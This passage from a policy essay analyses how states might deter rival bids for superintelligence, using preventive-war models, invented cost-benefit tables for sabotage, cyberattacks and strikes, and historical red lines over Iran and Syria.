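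Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 may be another. American negotiators had met Iran's foreign minister less than 48 hours earlier. Trump said Iran's nuclear programme posed an imminent threat, but the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* says he offered no evidence. The association is critical of how Washington handled the talks, however, and the American government may have had evidence it did not publish.

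Most models of war caused by shifting power assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and finds that the older models predict too much war. Governments today disagree about whether superintelligence is even possible, and that doubt may hold them back from acting. But estimates based on past capabilities could also keep a government calm until AI suddenly began improving itself, leaving the government little time to act.

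Debs and Monteiro's model is of little help when both rivals are making bids for superintelligence, or when a developer cannot control its own bid. The simplified version also doesn't account for a rival with nuclear weapons. The United States could invade Iraq without risking nuclear retaliation, but neither it nor China could bomb the other's datacentres with the same confidence.

### Different responses need different evidence

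A government does not have to choose between war and doing nothing. If a successful bid would cost it 1,000, it should take a given step when:

chance of a bid × chance that the step stops it × 1,000 > cost of the step

The costs and chances in this table are again invented.

| Step | Cost to the declaring state | Chance of stopping the bid | Chance of a bid needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference with a training run | 5 | 20% | 2.5% |
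| Cyberattack that disables a datacentre | 40 | 50% | 8% |
| Missile strike | 400 | 80% | 50% |

On these figures, a single sign that raised the chance of a bid to 30% would justify the cyberattack but not the missiles. Two independent signs would justify both. This supports the graduated steps that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, because a government can take the milder steps on fairly weak evidence.

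Mistakes are also more common with steps that have little downside, because a state can justify taking them on weaker evidence. A state that sabotages training runs whenever the chance of a bid passes 2.5% will mostly sabotage innocent developers. The expected loss from each step should include the risk of escalation. If covert interference had a 1% chance of starting a war with a loss of 1,000, its expected loss would rise from 5 to 15, and the state would need a 7.5% chance of a bid before using it.

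### Exact lines and vague ones

The rival's choice also depends on how clearly the declaring state has said what it forbids. At the United Nations in September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a cartoon of a bomb. Iran was not to accumulate enough 20% enriched uranium to make a weapon once it was enriched further. Iran stayed below that amount, partly by converting some of the uranium into oxide, but it installed thousands more centrifuges, which would let it make a bomb's worth of material faster.

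In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line. He thinks Washington and its allies prefer tangible indicators and pay too little attention to a rival's goals. Policymakers who set limits on chips and training runs could make the same mistake, because these are easier to measure than a rival's reasons for building AI.

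Vague red lines cause a different problem. In August 2012, Barack Obama said he might change his approach to Syria's civil war if "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons were moved or used. By June 2013, the White House had concluded that Syria had used sarin several times on a small scale, but whether this crossed the line was open to interpretation. Syria launched a far larger attack that August. Obama then prepared air strikes but did not carry them out, and Syria agreed to give up its declared stockpile.

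American officials were also deliberately vague about Iran. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that most of their public statements were worded to deter Iran and reassure allies without escalating too soon. In 2021 Joe Biden promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch", and his envoy, Robert Malley, said Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". *A Redline for Iran?*, by Brewer and Miller, discusses more specific limits Biden might set. Despite these vague threats, Iran kept adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60% until the attacks of June 2025, though the threats may have helped to discourage it from taking the last steps to a weapon.

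Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear work. They also use a legal analogy for vague red lines, in which loose words such as "reasonable" still restrain people, while tax law, which tries to be exact, is particularly fragile. But courts have defined "reasonable" in many decisions that people can look up. Washington and Beijing would have no judge to decide what a vague red line means, and they might face only one case.

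Suppose a rival thinks the declaring state's limit on training runs is equally likely to be 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and is considering a run of 3 × 10^25. As before, the state punishes 80% of violations and 10% of innocent programmes. The rival therefore expects a 45% chance of punishment if it goes ahead and 10% if it does not, so the penalty has to exceed about 2.9 times the gain to deter it. If the rival knew the limit was 10^25, the penalty would have to exceed only about 1.4 times the gain. No penalty would deter the run if the rival knew the limit was 10^26, because the run would be permitted.

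A vague limit therefore gives some protection against a run that a loose exact limit would allow, but less than a strict exact limit would. It also exposes an ordinary company that wants to train a better chatbot to the same 45% risk.

A red line can leave a rival room to get around it if it is imprecise, impossible to check or drawn at an arbitrary point, or if it leaves another route open. A line at the intelligence recursion would not be arbitrary, because research might change abruptly there, but the recursion is hard to define and observe. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is precise but arbitrary, and better methods will open routes that stay below it. Even a well-drawn line may fail, because a rival can simply ignore it. Altman and Powers (2022) give this warning in *When Redlines Fail*, though they do not think governments should abandon red lines altogether.

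If a government keeps its public line vague and decides privately which evidence would trigger which response, the private rule cannot influence a rival that doesn't know about it. Baliga et al. find that a defender deters better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation plan, provided that the plan does not call for more retaliation after every signal. For a superintelligence bid, that might mean publicly promising a severe response to strong evidence, and only questions or a request for inspection after a single ambiguous sign.
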